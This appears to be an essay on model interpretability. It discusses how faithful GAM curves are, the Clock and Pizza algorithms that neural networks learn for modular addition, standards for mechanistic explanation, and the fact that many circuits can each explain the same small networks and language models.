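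The best argument for constraining a model with expert knowledge is that the constraints protect against errors even if nobody reads the curves. A doctor can look through the pneumonia model's 56 terms, but Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with more than 4,000, which they concede is too many for experts to examine carefully.

However, builders can impose only the constraints they think of. The 1990s researchers knew about asthma but might not have thought to constrain chest pain. Some violations of the expected direction are also informative. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that the predicted risk of death in intensive care dipped as systolic blood pressure passed 175, 200 and 225. Chang, Tan and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. A monotonic curve would have removed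 this evidence that the treatment helped.

InterpretML now supports constraints during training, but in the GitHub discussion its developers almost always recommend editing the trained model instead. They make exceptions for exploratory work and for cases where the builder is certain of the effect's direction, as in some physical systems. Their advice seems right for the pneumonia data, where the builders had to discover the treatment effect before they could decide how to handle it.

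### Different curves for the same data

Reading what a model learned is less useful if another equally accurate model would have learned something else. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal for every patient in the data. Then the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ all give the same predictions for these patients. Yet x₂ has no effect in the first model, raises the output in the second and lowers it in the third.

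Inputs don't have to be identical for this to happen. Statisticians use the term concurvity for cases where some curve hᵢ of one input is close to a sum of curves of the others,

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summing over j ≠ i.

The predictions then barely change if we add any multiple of hᵢ to the curve for xᵢ and subtract the same multiple of each hⱼ from the curve for xⱼ.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, tested this with neural additive models, in which a small neural network computes each curve. In their simulated data, the output depended directly on X₁, X₅ and X₆, and X₅ was X₃² plus a little noise. The average error on new data was 0.528 with the correct three inputs and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅. Random noise in the output accounted for 0.5 of each error, and the difference between the two errors was about as large as the variation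 between training runs. An analyst without access to the simulation could easily have settled on the wrong explanation.

Chang and colleagues found similar ambiguity in the real pneumonia data, where four ways of fitting a GAM produced AUCs between 0.850 and 0.853. To see which method recovered the right curves, the researchers kept the patients' inputs but simulated the outcomes from known curves. They scored each method from 0 for the least faithful to 100 for the most, and took its worst result over five simulations. The best method scored 64.4. Splines, a traditional method that fits smooth curves, scored 3.6, even though their AUC on the real outcomes was 0.852. The scale is relative, so 3.6 doesn't mean that the curves were useless, but no one could have told from the AUC that other methods had come much closer to the true curves.

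The choice of method can also hide bias. On the COMPAS rearrest data, a GAM that favoured a few strong inputs showed almost no effect of race, while one built from splines showed a large effect. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.745 and 0.743. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse model can move a racial effect into correlated inputs, much as a constraint on asthma could move its effect into wheezing.

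Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, sampled 10,000 GAMs that fitted a set of intensive-care data almost equally well. They wanted to check whether a sudden dip in one curve, for a measure of how well oxygen reaches the blood, was genuine. The dip appeared in 7,012 of the models, but in some of the others the curve jumped up at the same point. Only about 0.012% of the patients had values in that range, so the models could differ widely there with little loss of accuracy. Chang and colleagues had explained a similar dip by missing measurements that someone had replaced with the average. That may be correct, but a reader with a different model might have had to explain a jump instead.

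One remedy, proposed in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023), is to penalise correlation between the curves during training. Zhang and colleagues object that when two inputs are identical, the penalised model picks one arbitrarily. They also found that curves could still be related non-linearly after the penalty had reduced their correlation.

Caruana and colleagues would answer that their curves accurately explain the model's own predictions, even though those predictions rest on correlation. Once a builder has chosen a model, its additive function determines the curves up to constants. If a patient asks why this model gave her a high score, the existence of other models doesn't make the answer wrong. Räz defended linear models with unstable weights in much the same way.

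The reply does not remove the problem for someone repairing the model, because deleting the asthma curve removes the treatment effect only if training put the whole effect there, rather than sharing it with wheezing or lung disease. The models can also give different predictions for unusual patients. For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the model 2x₁ gives 2 and the model 5x₁ − 3x₂ gives 5.

The range of good models can help settle whether to require a curve to rise or fall throughout. In a diabetes data set, Zhong and colleagues wanted the blood-pressure curve to fall throughout, but the fitted curve jumped up at about 60. They took 0.04 seconds to find a model with a falling curve and a loss within about 1% of the best. They were therefore using the constraint only to choose between models that the data supported about equally. Failing to find such a model would have been evidence against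 the constraint, or a reason to look for something like the asthma effect.

### Demand and supply in UK inflation

Economists often have firm views about the direction of an input's effect, and they often work with many correlated inputs. *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* (Buckmann and Potjagailo, Bank of England working paper, September 2025) combines additivity with monotonicity to make forecasts easier to explain. Its block-additive models add up one contribution from each group, or block, of inputs instead of one from each input. Inputs can interact within a block but not across blocks.

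The main example is the UK inflation model in *Blockwise Boosted Inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025). It uses more than 50 monthly indicators from 1989 to 2024, with separate blocks for the inflation trend and for global and domestic demand and supply. Each of up to 200 training rounds adds one small tree to every block. Because the model adds the blocks' contributions together, an economist can state how many percentage points of predicted inflation came from each block.

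But blocks alone cannot separate demand from supply, because some indicators reflect both. When demand is strong, unemployment tends to fall and inflation to rise, but when supply is disrupted, both may rise. The economists therefore put unemployment in both a demand block, where a rise can only lower predicted inflation, and a supply block, where a rise can only increase it. Without these constraints, the demand contribution drifted slowly and did not reflect the downward pressure on inflation during the 2008 financial crisis.

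The model's forecast errors were 10% to 25% lower than those of a simple model based on past inflation, and removing the blocks and constraints did not improve the forecasts. But the structure limits what the model can reveal. It excludes interactions between blocks, and estimating a single indicator's effect within a block still requires Shapley values, a post hoc method. The constraints also guarantee that the demand and supply contributions will follow the theory, so those contributions are not evidence for it.

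Monotonicity within each block doesn't make the whole forecast monotonic in unemployment, since a falling curve plus a rising one can have almost any shape. It also doesn't fully determine how the forecast is split between demand and supply. If u is unemployment, a demand effect of −2u and a supply effect of +u give the same total as −3u and +2u, and both pairs obey the constraints. Other indicators help narrow the choice, but Buckmann and colleagues found that blocks trained earlier accounted for a larger share of the prediction. They therefore shuffled the order in every round and tried several fixed orders. Supply remained the largest contributor to the recent surge in inflation in every case, so that finding is more secure than the exact number of percentage points the model assigns to demand.

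## Neural networks trained on modular addition

Monotonic constraints suit tasks where each input has a better and a worse direction, which modular addition lacks. To add two numbers from 0 to 11 modulo 12, one adds them as usual and subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more, as on a clock face. When the first number is 6, raising the second from 5 to 6 lowers the result from 11 to 0. The same change raises the result from 10 to 11 when the first number is 5, so the function isn't additive either. Sufficient feature sets don't help, because changing either number alone always changes the result, so the only sufficient set is always both numbers.

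Anyone can state the rule for modular addition in one sentence, so by Räz's standard people understand this function very well. But when researchers first trained neural networks on it, they didn't know what procedure the networks had learned. Modular addition therefore tests the mechanistic definition on its own.

### Adding numbers as angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, trained to add modulo 113. The network receives each number as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5. It trained on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all of the others correctly.

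Nanda and colleagues studied the network's weights and worked out the algorithm it uses, which researchers now call the Clock. The algorithm is easiest to follow with an example such as 9 + 5 modulo 12.

1. **Numbers become angles.** The network's first layer assigns each number a position on a circle. With 12 numbers, neighbours are 30° apart, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
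2. **Trigonometric identities add the angles.** The middle layers combine the four values:

   cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

   sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The result is the position at 60°, because 270° + 150° = 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. The last layer then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and 60°. The number 2 is at 60°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1, and becomes the output.

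No step checks whether the total has reached 12, because going round the circle does the subtraction automatically.

The weakness of this method is that nearby answers score almost as well. The numbers 1 and 3 are only 30° from the right position and score 0.87. On a circle of 113 numbers, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network therefore uses several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, and adds up the scores. Suppose that a second circle places neighbouring numbers 150° apart:

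| Possible answer | First circle (30° steps) | Second circle (150° steps) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now scores 1 higher than the next-best answer, instead of 0.13 higher. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

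### The evidence for the algorithm

A circle's frequency is the number of full turns it takes to count through all the numbers once. The five circles had the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so the account predicts that the score for each answer c is approximately

score(c) = Σ αₖ · cos(360° · k(a + b − c)/113),

where k runs over those five frequencies and the α's are constants. This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for every possible answer to every pair. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The network's departures from the formula were therefore mostly noise.

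Researchers also found the intermediate steps inside the network. In each of the ten directions that the output layer reads, a single cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 each closely followed a formula with one frequency. Replacing those neurons' actual values with the formula's values raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

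A good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. Blocking the ten directions made the network perform worse than random guessing.

Knowing the mechanism also helped Nanda and colleagues explain grokking, a network's delayed success on examples it wasn't trained on. Their network memorised its training pairs early but didn't do well on unseen pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. By measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, they found that the Clock circuit had formed gradually between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes. The loss on both training and unseen pairs barely changed during that time, so the network's answers alone would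 not have revealed that the circuit was forming.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which some networks trained on data with many wrong labels got only 0.40% of answers right. The researchers extracted the angular offsets of the waves in these networks' weights and used them to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8%. Some of that accuracy came from the clean wave shapes, which the researchers supplied themselves, but the offsets must have carried much of the algorithm.

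### Averaging instead of adding

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. (They are not the Zhong and colleagues who sampled additive models of intensive-care data.) The Clock algorithm must multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in the input contributes to a calculation. When the researchers held attention constant, the network learned what they call the Pizza algorithm.

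The Pizza also places numbers on circles, but it then averages the two positions. Modulo 12, the average of 9, at (0, −1), and 5, at (−0.87, 0.5), is (−0.43, −0.25), which is at 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge. Averaging halves the summed angle, so the network doubles it: 2 × 210° = 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. Pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the circle, but doubling gives them the same angle. For example, the average for 1 + 1 is at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. The doubling requires only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute without attention.

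The Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(d/2)|, where d is the angle between the two inputs. For 9 and 5, which are 120° apart, this halves every score. For numbers opposite each other, every score is zero because their average is always the centre of the circle. The average is therefore the same for 1 and 7 as for 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but many pairs come close. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another, so the network again needs several circles.

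Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing circles. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular differences between the two inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network reduced to three got 100%. The Pizza formula also explained over 99% of the variance in the scores from each of the Pizza network's main circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

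Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm to the other by varying the strength of attention. Many networks fitted neither algorithm. Among one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left detailed analysis for later work. So even on this task, knowing how one successful network works does not make the next one transparent.

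### Same answers, different procedures

The Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers to all 3,481 pairs modulo 59, so a definition of transparency based only on inputs and outputs must classify them the same way. Under the mechanistic definition, one network can be transparent while another that computes the same function is opaque.

This depends on what counts as the output. If it includes the scores for all 59 possible answers, the networks compute different functions, because only the Pizza's scores should depend on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference in one of their tests to tell the networks apart. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that the Clock formula fitted a Pizza network's complete scores better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, so someone who had only the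 scores would probably have concluded that the network was a Clock. The network had added weaker waves at twice the main frequencies, which strengthened the right answer where the Pizza alone would have been unreliable.

Someone who only needs correct sums can test the network on all 3,481 input pairs and rely on the results without knowing anything about the circles it uses to compute them.

The difference matters to an engineer changing the network. Deleting all but three circles is harmless in Zhong and colleagues' Clock network but causes errors on almost 9% of pairs in their Pizza network. If the engineer stores the weights less precisely to save memory, a Pizza network will probably fail first on pairs of nearly opposite numbers, so she can test those. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports a similar problem with editing. Its 30 recurrent networks all reached 100%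 accuracy on another task, but the smallest group of units that could transfer an answer from one run to another contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An edit designed for one of these networks might therefore miss part of another's circuit.

The procedure also matters when nobody can test every input, as with a language model, where almost all possible inputs are untested. Partway through training, Nanda and colleagues' network had memorised the pairs it was trained on and got them all right. A network that used the Clock would have given the same answers on those pairs. The two networks would differ only on other pairs, and someone who knew their mechanisms could predict which one would fail there.

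### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one method, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders after dividing by smaller numbers with no common factor. For example, the answer to 9 + 5 modulo 12 must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it could be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It must also leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and of those four numbers only 2 does.

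A prime such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that each circle instead narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and that combining the circles leaves one candidate. Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments on networks of several designs matched this prediction.

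In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally. They studied hundreds of trained networks, as well as the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. If a network adds angles before its neurons act, the combined inputs should lie on a circle. In the published Clock network, they filled a disc, as they do when a network averages positions, and the neurons' activity depended on the distance between the two inputs. The networks with and without adjustable attention were almost indistinguishable by these measures.

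The circles, the key frequencies and the form of the final scores in Nanda and colleagues' account still stand. The dispute is about the middle step, where the network combines the two angles. It arose almost three years after Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. The interventions had shown which frequencies the network needed, but did not settle how it combined the two angles.

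Whether two networks share an algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. A still more general description would fit every network that adds modulo 59 correctly, but it would describe only the function. A supporter of the mechanistic definition therefore has to say how detailed an account must be. For example, an engineer who plans to delete circles needs to know about the Pizza's weakness on opposite pairs, which the shared template leaves out.

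*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses why training produces this mechanism, tracing two-layer networks from their random starting weights to the finished algorithm. Each neuron begins with several frequencies, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate. Each finished neuron gives a noisy signal, but the neurons at each frequency have evenly spread offsets, so their errors cancel and the right answer wins a kind of majority vote.

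This partly achieves what Lipton called algorithmic transparency, which he thought deep learning lacked, although the frequencies a network learns still depend on chance. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theory assumes waves are relevant by describing the weights as waves from the start, and it tries to derive the waves from the training data instead.

The same trigonometry has appeared in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image-generating model that received its numbers as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had seen no clear pattern of frequencies there, but one appears when each number is relabeled by its exponent, which turns multiplication into addition. For example, modulo 5, 4 is 2² and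 3 is 2³, so 4 × 3 is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

These disputes are easier to follow with a precise idea of what researchers are looking for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

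- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the network itself, not about a larger system that contains it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist inside the network, such as patterns of activation.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces the steps by which the input produces the output, so a correlation is not enough.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

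Nanda and colleagues' explanation meets all four criteria. It concerns one network, identifies directions and neurons inside it, describes how each stage leads to the next, and predicts the effect of removing a frequency. Because the explanation is falsifiable, later work was able to challenge its middle step.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps match the model's internal steps, so that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer are close to the real ones. The rule "add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is 12 or more" has perfect behavioural faithfulness to any network that adds correctly modulo 12, but it has no explanatory faithfulness to a Clock or a Pizza, because neither computes the ordinary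 total. The two kinds of faithfulness can also differ for a detailed formula. In Yip and colleagues' network, the Clock formula matched the scores better but described the wrong steps.

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish a narrow technical sense of "mechanistic", which requires a causal claim about the model, from a broad one that covers any study of its internals. They add that people also use the word for a particular research community, or for interpretability research in general. Finding that a network represents numbers as points on a circle is mechanistic in the broad sense, but the narrow sense also requires showing that the network uses the circle to get its answers. Only the narrow sense fits the mechanistic definition of transparency, because a pattern inside a model may play no part in producing its output.

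Even a causal account can leave a step unexplained. Yip and colleagues point out that Nanda's group and Zhong's both described the inputs and outputs of the network's middle layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. In Pizza networks, Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The total area is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), the score the network has to compute.

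Yip and colleagues then measured how good this explanation was using compact proofs, a method that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes in general form. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a limit on the model's errors. A better explanation gives a tighter limit and a proof that needs less computation. Without any explanation, one would have to run the layer on every possible input. Using their explanation, Yip and colleagues proved from the weights alone that the layer's approximation error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to parts of the calculation that they do not yet understand.

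A compact proof also connects the two definitions of transparency, because it uses knowledge of a mechanism to guarantee something about behaviour, which is the aim of the structural definition. But Equifax can prove that its credit model is monotonic by checking the signs of a few hundred paths, whereas Yip and colleagues needed a detailed theory of a much simpler task to prove a loose bound.

### How far larger models have been explained

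The main objection to the mechanistic definition is that such complete accounts exist mostly for small networks on simple tasks. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. They could also recognise the trigonometric identities because they already knew the function, whereas there is no known formula for what a language model should say next or for who will repay a loan.

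*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reviews several examples of progress since then, including a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. The model answers questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" with the same 28 neurons that it uses for ordinary sums. It converts June to 6 and adds 8 to get 14, using circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 rather than a circle of 12 months. Later layers then reduce 14 to 2, which is February. If the model continues to use this circuit, people have some reason to trust it on untested sums.

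Researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. The researchers also gave the model a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. They found features in the model that represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis of a bile duct problem. This is good evidence that the pre-eclampsia diagnosis helped to produce the original answer.

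These accounts of Claude are less complete than those of the small networks. Researchers obtain them by training a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations with parts that are easier to interpret. They then draw a graph of the parts that were active for one prompt and remove most of the connections. Whatever the second network fails to reproduce goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the medical example justifies trust only in that type of diagnosis for that type of case. They also warn that large models often have several mechanisms for the same task, some of them unreliable, so finding a sound one does not establish that it controls the answer.

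Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. By the mechanistic definition, some behaviours of large language models were partly transparent by late 2026, but no large model was transparent as a whole.

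## Small networks with several valid explanations

Better tools may let researchers explain more of each large model, but a deeper objection to the mechanistic definition is that more than one mechanism may fit the description "the mechanism a model uses." The researchers who argued over the Clock and the Pizza assumed that each network follows one algorithm that people could in principle identify. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks so small that a computer could list the candidate explanations and check each one.

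### Every circuit in a network that computes XOR

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, a logical function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to produce XOR in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". Explaining the network therefore requires identifying which gates it uses and where they are.

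Some researchers look for a circuit and then work out what it computes. To test this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each unit as a logic gate by choosing a threshold and counting activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0. A reading was valid if every unit's gate correctly predicted that unit's value from the units feeding into it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 536 each.

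Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network's internal computation perfectly. The two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways in total. So the circuit, the interpretation of a circuit, the algorithm and its location all had alternatives.

Other small networks also had several valid explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates and increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit reading. The true counts may be higher, because the search skipped the densest circuits. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations,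 but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Two readings of one circuit

An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have more than one reading. Suppose it has two hidden units,

u = a + b and v = max(0, a + b − 0.5),

and answers "yes" if 3u − 4v is above 0.5.

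| Inputs a and b | u | v | 3u − 4v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | no |

Each hidden unit takes three values, so to treat it as a logic gate, which has only two, the reader has to choose which values count as on. Two different choices give readings that are correct for every input. If u counts as on from 1 upwards and v only at 1.5, then u computes "a or b", v computes "a and b", and the answer is "u and not v". If u counts as on only at 2 and v from 0.5 upwards, then u computes "a and b", v computes "a or b", and the answer is "v and not u".

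The same exchange occurs in another XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit. Half assign "not both" to one unit and "neither" to another, and the other half reverse them. Some of the 24 differ much less. Two of them, for example, differ only in the last gate, and only for a combination of values that never occurs. One could reasonably call these two the same explanation, so the raw counts overstate the disagreement.

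### Swapping internal values

Researchers can test a reading further by changing values inside the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory behind this test, causal abstraction, to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. They start with a map τ that translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

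τ(Run(network with change i)) = Run(algorithm with the matching change)

for every change i that the map covers. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm.

Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record an internal value. They then run it on another input, the base, but replace the value it would have computed there with the recorded one. They make the same swap in the algorithm. The algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of source-base pairs for which it gives the same answer as the network.

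Suppose both inputs to the small network are 1 in the source and 0 in the base, and we copy u from the source into the base. Now u is 2 and v is 0, so the network computes 6 and outputs "yes". If u means "a or b", the algorithm also gives "yes", because u is on and v is off. If u means "a and b", the algorithm computes "v and not u" and gives "no". Over all 16 source-base pairs, the "or" reading of u matches the network 16 times and the "and" reading only 6 times. The test can therefore reject a reading that fits the network's normal behaviour perfectly.

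More than one algorithm can still pass. Suppose an algorithm works out XOR in one step, stores the answer in u and v together, and then reports it. If we swap both values at once, the network always gives the source's answer, as we would expect from this algorithm. The algorithm is consistent with the account that uses "or" and "and", but less detailed. Méloux and colleagues also found algorithms that use different gates. They listed 56 formulas for XOR with at most three levels of gates, and four of them perfectly matched the network with the 24 readings.

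### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

The test also depends on which maps researchers allow. In the small network, each variable had its own unit, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore often rotate the activation space first, so that a variable can correspond to a direction instead of a unit. The definition of causal abstraction also allows maps other than rotations.

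Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the maps, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm, that different inputs never produce the same internal state at any layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has a state that leads to it. Because the internal state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable the algorithm needs from that state. After a swap, the map can also give a state that produces the algorithm's answer, so the researcher attributes to the network computation that the map performs.

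Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with Kristi giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Flexible maps reached almost perfect accuracy even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained. Using only linear maps therefore avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some small networks do not.

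Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are willing to say that the network carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense, because people can use the map to control the network's answers. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well, because a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. In their example, the task is to judge whether two pairs of faces are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If a child or a network really compares the faces within each pair first, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, but a contrived map fitted to faces gives no reason to expect this.

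Prediction is a sensible requirement for an explanation, but the predictions have to cover new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues scored their maps on examples held out from training, so the maps for random networks had already met a weaker version of this requirement. The requirement also helps little with XOR, which has only four inputs.

### Circuits and neuron groups in language models

Researchers have found several circuits for one task in language models as well as in small networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the task with the two names in GPT-2, an early language model. They found one circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time when the researchers switched off the rest of the model. Removing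 either circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found this way is one of many valid realisations and should not be called the mechanism for the task.

Different circuits may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits for rare words were larger, but their extra connections also helped with common words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests were capable of finding a difference, since they detected one in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in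 the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so researchers can't assume that the variety is harmless. It also considered the problems these differences would cause in a regulatory filing.

The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, and the model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how many neurons such a change requires, using three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character?" This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", for 28 of the 32 questions tested across the models.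 Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in the following cases:

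| Model | Questions with separate sufficient subsets |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 |

Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident, but for only 4 of the 13 others. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the models' scores, without checking the text they would generate.

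These subsets are weaker evidence against a single mechanism than they appear. The sum of the neurons' individual effects, scaled down somewhat, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. When contributions add up and the answer changes at a threshold, several separate groups can each cross it, just as different sets of facts can each qualify someone for a loan. A single account of all 12 contributions would cover most of what Yavuz observed, but presenting any one sufficient group as the neurons responsible for the answer would be misleading.

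Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how easily a group of neurons can look like an explanation. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing. The model needed the neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

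### The argument for one ideal explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a definite explanation of a network's behaviour to find. They call it the "ur-explanation", the ideal account in terms of the internal structures the network has learned, and judge the faithfulness of other explanations against it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case on the No Miracles argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. It holds that successful scientific theories are probably close to the truth, because otherwise their success in predicting new observations would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this reasoning to networks, arguing that those that do well on new data probably contain structures that correspond to the world. They then argue that a researcher's explanation of a network is probably close to the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the network's activations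 at every layer, including after interventions.

They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this does not follow. Their argument gives a reason to believe that a successful explanation is approximately true, but it does not rule out another that is equally successful. They could reply that XOR is a poor test because a network with four possible inputs leaves almost no new cases to test. That is fair, but it does not address the circuits in GPT-2.

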